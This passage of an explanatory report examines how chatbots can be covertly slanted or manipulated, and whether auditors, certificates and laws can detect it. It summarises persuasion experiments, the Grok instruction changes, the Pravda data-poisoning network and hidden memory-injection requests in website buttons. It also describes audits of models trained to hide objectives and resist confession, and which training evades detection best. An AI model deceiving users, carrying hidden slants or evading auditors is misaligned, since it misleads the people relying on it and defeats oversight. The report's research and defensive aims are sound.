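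In the other task, participants divided a city's budget among four areas, asked the chatbot for comments and then revised their figures. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative chatbot talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked about equality and vulnerable residents. Someone who checked each sentence for errors might have found none. Even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, which suggests that it is hard to say what an unslanted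 answer would be.

When asked, 54 per cent of those who had used a slanted chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because some people would say the same of any chatbot that discussed politics.

### False explanations

Slanted answers often come with reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong, and some participants also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3.

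An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the size of the effects. A wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Wrong verdicts had a larger effect on true headlines, lowering belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because wrong verdicts more often contradict what people already think, which leaves their ratings more room to change. Each person saw both right and wrong verdicts from the same system, so the experiment tested whether people could resist a false explanation, not whether they could detect a consistent slant.

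### How many people noticed

The share of people who noticed varies widely between these experiments, and much of the variation probably comes from how the researchers measured it. In one experiment in the table, *AI Watchdog*, people could flag a chatbot's replies as manipulative while using it.

| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Two products (2024)** | Saying so when asked | 61% |
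| **Political slant (2024)** | Saying so when asked | 54% |
| **Money problems (2025)** | Mentioning it unasked | 13% or 29% |
| **Personal conflicts (2025)** | Mentioning it unasked | 8% or 10% |
| **Sponsored books (2026)** | Saying so when asked | 22%, or 15% if hidden |
| ***AI Watchdog* (2026)** | Flagging at least one reply | 20% |

Asking people whether a chatbot tried to influence them can make them suspect that it did, but counting only those who bring it up themselves misses anyone who had doubts and said nothing. The book experiment probably gives the best estimate of how often shoppers notice. It used a direct question, a large catalogue and current models, and most of those who reported bias could support their answer by naming a promoted book.

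No experiment measured whether people notice being steered by the answer to a question like the woman's. She might find the steering harder to notice than the book buyers did, since a single "yes, it is safe" gives her no list of products in which to see a pattern. Even if she later found that the answer was wrong, she might think it was an honest mistake, as many of the students misled by Jones and colleagues did.

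### Whether suspicion, warnings or knowledge helped

People who noticed the steering could still be influenced by it. In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, the assistant still changed the choices of people who noticed, but the effect was weaker. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between people who recognised the political slant and people who didn't, although they warn that their study may have been too small to detect one.

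One likely reason is that people who suspect a slant still lack the information they would need to correct for it. Someone who has just learned about covenant marriage from a chatbot may suspect the chatbot of a conservative slant, but she still has no other account of the subject. These comparisons could also understate the value of noticing, because the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed, and the people whom a chatbot pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice.

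Labels had at most a modest effect on book choices. When participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the share choosing a promoted book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent. That drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a real reduction of up to about 12 points. Labels can be worthwhile even if they don't change choices, because they disclose the promotion. But many participants seem not to have registered the labels, since on average they did poorly at identifying what the chatbot had promoted.

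The timing of a warning may matter more. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring particular brands. For some participants, a separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation. It explained the tricks to some groups beforehand and warned others when it detected one.

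Without any warning, people followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7 per cent. Advance briefings had no significant effect. Warnings that also required a written response had no significant effect either, but the rate in that group, 63.0 per cent, was not clearly different from 71.7 or 53.7 per cent. The groups had only about 30 people each. Every group received steered recommendations, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have followed the same recommendations from an honest chatbot.

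The warnings that worked did not make people flag more replies or report more awareness. Overall, 80 per cent of participants flagged nothing. Participants flagged flattery and excessive agreement in only 4 per cent of cases, yet followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with them. Warnings may simply have made people a little more cautious about whatever they read next.

Another group is testing a more detailed warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a panel that highlights suspect wording, names the tactic and the possible motive behind it, and can show how an assistant without that motive might have replied. Suspicion alone leaves people with nothing better to believe, and the alternative reply addresses that problem. In the woman's case, though, a monitor that looks for pushy or flattering language could miss a calm, false "yes", and it would have to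 get the pharmacology right to write her a better answer.

Knowledge of AI gave weak protection in the political experiment. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the slant on conservative topics, but the evidence for other groups and tasks was weaker or absent. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations. Both results are correlations, so something else about these people could explain them.

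Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a false explanation. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no less likely to be misled. But people who consider themselves knowledgeable aren't necessarily experts, and none of these experiments tested experts on their own subject, such as pharmacists on questions about drugs. People did resist explanations that failed to support the verdict, a flaw that readers can sometimes notice without knowing the subject.

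A user may also be able to weaken a slant by changing the question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes work by Wu and others in which most of 23 language models, when gently told to, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper then tested several short requests that a user might add. The most effective, asking for a table of the options side by side, reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes a price difference easy to see, but it would not have shown the woman that two reports of bleeding were missing.

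Developers can do more than users to keep chatbots from misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, participants were no more resistant to the misleading chatbots than to the honest ones. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. Later corrections also undid the damage. These protections would not help against a manipulator who controls the chatbot's instructions or whose claims nobody catches and corrects.

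### How strong open persuasion is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

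The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn large bonuses. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved opinions another 4.6 points beyond that. Coaching against the AI did not close the gap. In a final experiment, professional fundraisers increased donations to Save the Children by about 7 pence out of a £1 bonus, while an AI system increased them by 21 pence.

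AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI systems to roughly human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

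This is strong evidence about persuasion, but not yet about hidden manipulation. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or a machine, but they could see that their partner kept defending one policy and could discount its arguments. The researchers also compared different persuaders with one another, rather than an open aim with a disguised one. Those two may not work equally well, since the chatbot in the book experiment lost about half of its effect when it hid its purpose.

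Still, a manipulator could use the same ability to produce many plausible claims quickly, and most people would not recognise the false ones. The effect on opinions dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, but the woman might start taking the supplement the same evening, before the effect had faded.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments because outsiders seldom know what the people involved intended. Several involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions, which included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line, which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added without asking anyone.

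In May 2025, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed at once because the replies made no sense. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. In its statement, xAI did not name the person or explain the motive. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

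In July, Grok also posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed on outdated instructions that were active for 16 hours and made it echo users' extremist posts. Then people reading the steps Grok displays as it works saw it look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had searched for the views of its company and owner when asked what it thought, and xAI said it had changed the instructions. If that account is right, the slant was unintentional.

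Most of these slants came to light because they were clumsy or because users could read the instructions or see the model's steps. If the change in May had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed anything strange. The public has had to rely largely on xAI's own account of the causes.

Outsiders can also plant material for chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of websites, republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in 2024 by tracing connections between the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, later estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human readers, the nonprofit suggested that the articles might be intended for AI systems.

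In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 per cent of their answers. Some questions assumed the claim was true and others asked the chatbot to help spread it, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer falsehoods. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the problem.

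A smaller study later that year, by Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. Across four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The researchers thought a shortage of reliable pages on narrow topics explained this better than successful manipulation. Both explanations can be true, because a chatbot is most likely to use a planted page when there is little else to find. This should concern anyone asking about an obscure supplement, because the seller may have written most of the available information.

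A more direct method is to change what an assistant remembers about its user. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies had hidden requests in website buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Through these requests, the companies asked the assistant to remember them as trusted sources, so that it might favour them in later conversations. By examining links in email traffic over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 different requests from 31 companies.

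Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many answers they changed. It also said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot. But the report shows that ordinary businesses, not only governments, have tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants. A pharmacist who clicked a button that did this on a supplement company's page could pass on the company's view without knowing that anything had influenced her assistant.

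### Advertising and the sellers' promises

Chatbot advertising is different because the companies announce it. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google extended advertising to the AI answers above its desktop search results in May 2025. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. Under OpenAI's stated rules, advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately with a clear label. OpenAI also said it would not show them to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

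If OpenAI follows these rules, the woman should see no advertisement beside her question, and no advertiser should have influenced the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements to appear, attributes the same approach of leaving the answer unchanged to the search company Perplexity. The approach is sensible because a reader can ignore an advertisement in a box more easily than one written into a recommendation.

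A user can see whether there is an ad label below an answer, but not whether the answer would have been different without advertisers. The experiments with flights and books show that many models will promote a sponsor's product when told to. These companies sell advertising openly, but to find out whether advertisers affect the answers, someone would have to compare large numbers of them or see the company's internal instructions.

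### Short experiments and undiscovered cases

Most of the experiments lasted one session, while people may use the same chatbot for years. Repeated steering could have a larger effect, or it could give people more chances to notice a pattern. Only the study by Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months, and it tested whether the effects of a few conversations lasted, not the effects of continued use.

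Nearly all participants in the experiments were paid volunteers with little to lose. Someone choosing a free book may pay less attention than someone worried about a bleed, which would make the experiments overstate the danger. But people who know they are in a study may be unusually alert, which would make the experiments understate it. Researchers could not ethically settle this by steering real patients towards a dangerous supplement.

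The known cases are an even poorer guide to how common slanted systems are. People found them through readable instructions, replies that made no sense, public websites or links in emails. A developer who trained a model to give reassuring answers about one supplement would leave none of these traces. Ten known cases would mean about 11 in total if nine in ten slanted systems are discovered, but about a thousand if only one in a hundred is. No study has yet estimated which rate is closer to the truth.

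## Whether outside checks can make delegated trust deserved

The woman with the blood thinner doesn't have the time, skill or access to find a carefully hidden slant, so a verifier would have to look for it for her. But she can't judge a verifier's work any better than she can judge the chatbot's answer, and a company that can slant a chatbot can also pay for a favourable report. Her reason for believing the verifier has to be one she can assess without knowing pharmacology or computer science.

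### Agreement between rivals

Carl Shulman suggested such a reason in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with opposing interests each train an AI system, or have experts they trust inspect one.
2. They all aim for a system that predicts accurately what happens in the world.
3. If the systems instead gave answers that suited their owners, they would disagree wherever the owners' interests conflict.
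4. The systems agree.
5. The shared answer therefore probably reflects the evidence, and a bystander can see this without understanding how any of the systems work.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. As the calculation about copied answers showed, a second source adds evidence only if it is less likely to agree with a wrong answer than with a right one. Rivalry makes agreement on a wrong answer less likely when somebody has arranged that answer. Suppose a trade body for supplement makers has its own experts inspect one system, and an insurer that pays for hospital treatment has different experts inspect another. If both systems say the supplement is safe, the woman has little reason to suspect a sales pitch, because the insurer would lose money whenever it had to pay for treating a bleed.

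Shulman also expects agreement among the parties' systems to change what people can get away with saying. Today a newspaper can report only that one party claims something and another denies it. If it could add that every party's system gives the same answer, a politician who misreported that answer would make an error that anyone could expose by running a system, much like citing a book that does not exist.

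Outside checks depend on who does the inspecting. Most voters could not evaluate a system's code or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so Shulman wants each faction to have people it trusts among those who build or audit the systems. In discussing how to prevent coups, he notes that American election supervisors must include both parties, since neither would accept supervision by the other alone. He suggests that American conservatives might more readily believe Grok than a chatbot from a company they see as hostile, and that agreement between the two would be most valuable when Grok told them something they did not expect. But Grok was later instructed to ignore sources critical of Trump and Musk, which favoured the people who had made some conservatives trust it. Because a verifier can deceive people who share its politics, the evidence has to come from the agreement between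 systems.

Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, develops the proposal in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to check AI systems. Many groups with different politics could each verify claims about one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking system and see whether the results converge. Separate training should give stronger evidence, because everyone inspecting a single system may miss the same flaw. But few groups can afford to train a leading model, so a patients' charity would in practice have to inspect someone else's.

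### Tests for a slant

Finnveden also lists what independent evaluators could measure and publish. The right-hand column of the table applies his tests to the woman's chatbot.

| What evaluators would measure | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| **How many statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false** | Invented facts about the supplement |
| **Results of lie-detection tests on the system** | Reassurance that conflicts with the system's own information |
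| **Contradictions between contexts or audiences** | Reassurance for patients but warnings for pharmacists |
| **Changes in tone, evasiveness or sources when a similar question touches the developer's interests** | Gentler treatment of a sponsor's supplement than of a rival's |
| **Whether people answer related questions worse after talking with the system** | True statements that leave a false impression |

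The last test could catch the chatbot that left out two reports of bleeding, because people who had talked with it would underestimate the risk.

Evaluators can also compare a chatbot's answers to similar questions, which they can do without knowing the right answer. Suppose a chatbot reassures people 45 per cent of the time about a sponsor's supplement, but only 30 per cent of the time about a rival product with the same ingredients. An evaluator who asked about each product 20 times could easily see a gap that large by chance. If she asked about each 400 times, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. No ordinary user will ask 800 questions, so the woman would need a verifier to find the difference.

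The evaluator still has to suspect the right topic. Finnveden's method narrows her search a good deal by directing her to subjects in which the developer has a political or commercial interest. This doesn't help if an outsider planted the slant, because the developer may have no interest in the supplement.

### How agreement could mislead

Anyone can call their organization an institute for honest AI, and Shulman concedes that bystanders may not be able to tell a real one from a fake. He replies that some institutions will have the skill to follow the same procedures and get the truth for themselves. This helps a person who already trusts one of those institutions. The woman doesn't have to tell every real verifier from every fake one if her pharmacist's professional body has competent people and she has good reason to believe what it publishes.

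Outside verification helps the patient in Levy's argument much less. She trusts a wellness website, and the website can recommend its own verifier. Rivalry offers her some protection because an opponent is harder to fake than an expert. An insurer has a public history of trying to reduce hospital bills, while a newly founded institute has no record that would show its interests. But one company could secretly fund two verifiers that appear to disagree on other matters and agree about its product. She would need to know who pays them, which she can at least ask without technical training.

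Honest rivals can also be wrong together, and past a certain point their unanimity is a reason to wonder whether they relied on the same evidence. The trade body and the insurer might both use systems trained on the same few optimistic studies, and neither would have any motive to notice. Suppose the published evidence is misleading on 4 per cent of questions like the woman's, so that every system gets those wrong, and that on the rest each system is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single system's answer is then right 91 per cent of the time. When two systems agree, their answer is right 95 per cent of the time, but when ten agree the figure drops to 93 per cent. This is because all ten would give the right answer only about 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is good, but they always agree when it is misleading.

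Shulman's emphasis on prediction provides part of an answer. If the studies are too optimistic, patients who take the supplement will bleed more often than the systems forecast, and new hospital records will show it. This kind of test works best when there are many largely independent outcomes. Shulman contrasts forecasts about a million individual workers, which provide a great deal of evidence, with forecasts about the whole economy, which has only one history. Forecasts about drug interactions are closer to the first kind, because thousands of patients take the same combinations, while judgments about whether a proposed law is wise are closer to the second. For such judgments, he would find rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and apply them to questions without. This assumes that the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that matter.

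People might also ignore honest systems because they prefer flattering ones. Shulman accepts that much political news sells by making readers feel good about their own side, but he points out that many readers who enjoy flattery also want a source that seems rigorous. He expects some of them to switch to honest sources once they can clearly see which ones are honest. Even 5 per cent of voters could decide elections if they acted on advice from honest systems.

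His reply depends on people being able to see the difference, but the experiments on sycophancy suggest that flattery makes a source look more trustworthy. The reply is more convincing about medicine than about politics. The woman would like to hear that the supplement is safe, but she has no political loyalty to defend and a strong interest in avoiding a bleed. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the truth, though he thinks it could make things much worse.

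### Certificates in a market for lemons

Most people would probably look for a seal of approval rather than follow a debate between rivals. Economists explain the need for one with a problem George Akerlof described in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*. In his example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't.

The same thing could happen to chatbots. Suppose a good drug-advice service costs £8 a month per user to run and is worth £10 to each user, while a poor one costs £2 and is worth £3. If users can't tell them apart and half of the services are good, users will pay at most the average value, £6.50. Good services can't cover their costs, so they close. Only poor ones remain, and users who would have paid £9 for a good service can't find one. In this example, good services survive only if they make up at least five-sevenths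 of the market. A trustworthy certificate would solve the problem by letting good services charge what they are worth.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose in such a market. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and learned after each one whether it was right. For each decision, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, which changed every time. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. Every good system and a third of the lemons had a high score on this label. The table shows how often participants who used a system picked a lemon.

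| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | With accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| **Three** | 32% | 6% |
| **Six** | 57% | 35% |
| **Nine** | 92% | 85% |

People used the label even though it was incomplete. It didn't change how often they relied on AI, but they chose better systems when they did. With three lemons in the market, they got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine lemons, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

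Part of the reason is that with nine lemons, three of the four systems with high scores are lemons, so someone who picks at random among the high scorers will choose a lemon 75 per cent of the time. A certificate that misses a third of bad systems is therefore much more useful in a market with few bad systems than in one with many, where people need it most.

Another 30 people had nine poor systems and one good one to choose from, and a second score let them identify all the poor ones. They delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions, although the good system was far more accurate than they were likely to be. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this. Whatever the cause, even a perfect certificate would leave some underreliance.

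The researchers wrote the labels in the experiment themselves, so it shows how people respond to honest labels. In a real market, sellers decide whether to apply for a label. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied the effects of that choice in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), comparing websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, with websites that didn't. Those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

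Edelman argues that this happened because TRUSTe issued seals without much checking. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a reputable one does, so if seals are easy to get, it has more reason to apply. Sites also paid TRUSTe fees, which gave it a motive not to turn them away. A visitor who knew all this should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying the seal. Most visitors didn't know it, and trust lock-in can protect a familiar seal just as it protects a familiar chatbot.

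Other schemes have done better. In studies that Erlei and colleagues review, making restaurants' hygiene grades more visible improved kitchen hygiene and drew customers towards cleaner restaurants. Published report cards for health care also changed how providers behaved, but led some to select patients to improve their own scores. A chatbot's developer could similarly raise its accuracy score by making it refuse difficult questions, but a patient with a complicated case would then get no help.

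### Who picks and pays the auditor

The clearest evidence that payment matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to choose and pay private firms to audit their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues sent independent teams to repeat the measurements. For one common pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit, while the independent teams found that 59 per cent did.

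In a two-year trial, the researchers randomly selected some of the factories for a different system. Under this system, they chose each factory's auditor at random, paid all auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

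Many of the auditors worked under both systems, so the false reports can't have come mainly from a lack of skill. But the trial changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the re-measuring all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A regulator who copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

Re-measuring is the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can put another probe in the same chimney, but if a verifier reports that a chatbot has no hidden slant, no simple instrument would show whether she missed one. One solution is to give verifiers some systems with deliberately planted slants and see how many they find. Researchers have begun to do this, though to test auditing methods rather than to discipline auditors.

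### What a verifier can find

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, ran an exercise of this kind. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to discover it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

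*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. With only four teams, the failure could partly reflect a difference in skill or luck. The result is still troubling for outside verifiers, because developers rarely show anyone their training data.

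Sheshadri and colleagues tested detection on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, while others argued against laws to regulate AI or promoted themselves. They trained most behaviours to appear only where relevant, and every model not to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model repeatedly with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

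With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second AI system to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the model apparently revealed more. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall. Shulman's hope that rivals will look inside a system and read off what it treats as true is therefore still some way from practical.

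Success rates varied widely around the averages. One type of model opposed AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 15 of 16 with the better tools. The way a model had been trained mattered even more. The researchers taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it, and others through example conversations. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51 per cent on the easiest group. It was 22 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the strongest training against confession, and on these models most tools made the agent less successful than conversation alone. Someone who wanted to hide a slant would presumably choose the training that hides it best.

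One of the planted behaviours resembles the chatbot that reassures desperate patients but is careful with pharmacists. A model with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. On two of these models, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts when it had them write the user's side of a conversation. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, from which the agent learned whom to impersonate. A verifier might use the same method to learn which patients a slanted chatbot treats differently, without having to guess.

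These figures could be too low or too high for real audits. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added through brief extra training may be easier to find than those that emerge more gradually. The agent also had ten guesses, and every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often it would accuse an honest system. False accusations are a real risk, since one of the tools made models admit to faults they did not have.

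A clean report from such a verifier would reassure the woman only a little. Suppose 20 per cent of chatbots are slanted and the verifier never flags one that isn't. The table shows how many of the chatbots that pass are still slanted.

| Slants the verifier finds | Slanted systems among those that pass |
|---|---|
| **22%** | 16% |
| **58%** | 10% |
| **80%** | 5% |
| **90%** | 2% |

In the earlier calculation, a reassuring answer was no longer good enough for her once about 5 per cent of chatbots were slanted. The verifier would therefore have to find at least four in five slants. The agent did so for some behaviours, but its average was lower. The certificate would be more useful if fewer chatbots were slanted before the check.

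Some slants may be impossible to detect with any test of this kind. Shulman discusses backdoors, which make a system behave normally until it receives a particular word or signal that nobody would produce by accident. He compares looking for them to inspecting Windows for hidden flaws. If Russia or China found a single deliberate flaw, they could stop buying the software, but they could never be sure they had found them all. Verifiers are in the same position, so a buyer can learn more from a bad report than from a good one.

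Access to the whole history of a system would help, as it did in Anthropic's exercise. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that rivals could inspect all the training data and repeat the training to see whether they got the same system. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have hidden deliberate flaws in software whose code anyone could read. But he agreed that more records give a manipulator more chances to make a mistake.

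The records are also what developers least want to hand over, particularly to a rival. Shulman suggests that a verifier with a weaker AI system could still learn something from a stronger one by cross-examining it, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, in which GPT-4 wrote computer programs with hidden flaws and the researchers tested ways of catching them. They made some progress but did not catch every flaw. In the woman's case, the weaker system could ask for every trial and case report that supports the word "safe" and look each one up, but it might not notice a report that the stronger system had left out.

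### Laws and promises

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to prohibiting slanted chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could well apply to a company that had its chatbot conceal a risk of bleeding to sell supplements. It probably would not apply to one whose chatbot nudged people towards a sponsored novel, because the harm would be too small.

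Public authorities enforce the ban, so the company neither picks nor pays its inspector. But the ban doesn't require anyone to test chatbots routinely for hidden slants, and an authority is unlikely to investigate a slant that nobody suspects. The Act's transparency duties don't fill this gap. As Erlei and colleagues describe them, they require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated content. The woman already knows she is talking to a chatbot, but she also needs to know whether someone has paid for its answer.

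Finnveden suggests a rule that would address this directly by forbidding anyone to pay a developer or another company to make its AI more favourable to the payer. Investigators could enforce it by tracing payments, without having to prove that an answer was misleading. He also suggests forbidding AI systems to contradict themselves systematically across audiences. He is more wary of a law against false statements, which could protect people if judges applied it only to blatant falsehoods but could also be used as a political weapon.

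AB 1405, one of two bills introduced in California in 2025 that dealt with verifiers, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help companies and patients avoid auditors with a bad history. By itself, it would not change who chooses or pays the auditor, as the Gujarat trial did, or make anyone look for slants.

The other bill, SB 813, originally proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have gained some protection if someone sued them over an injury. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but they could have chosen which organisation to approach, and organisations that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient. The strictness of certification would have depended largely on how quickly the attorney general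 withdrew approval from lax organisations. Each organisation would also have proposed its own plan for assessing risks, so some might have searched thoroughly for hidden slants and others not at all.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could in principle see the training data that mattered so much in Anthropic's exercise. But the essay is mainly about the pace of AI development, and evaluators who spend their time on dangerous capabilities may never check whether a chatbot favours a supplement. If each company also chooses and pays its own evaluators, they will have much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors had before the trial. The companies could avoid this by paying into a common fund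 and letting someone else, perhaps even a competitor, choose the evaluators.
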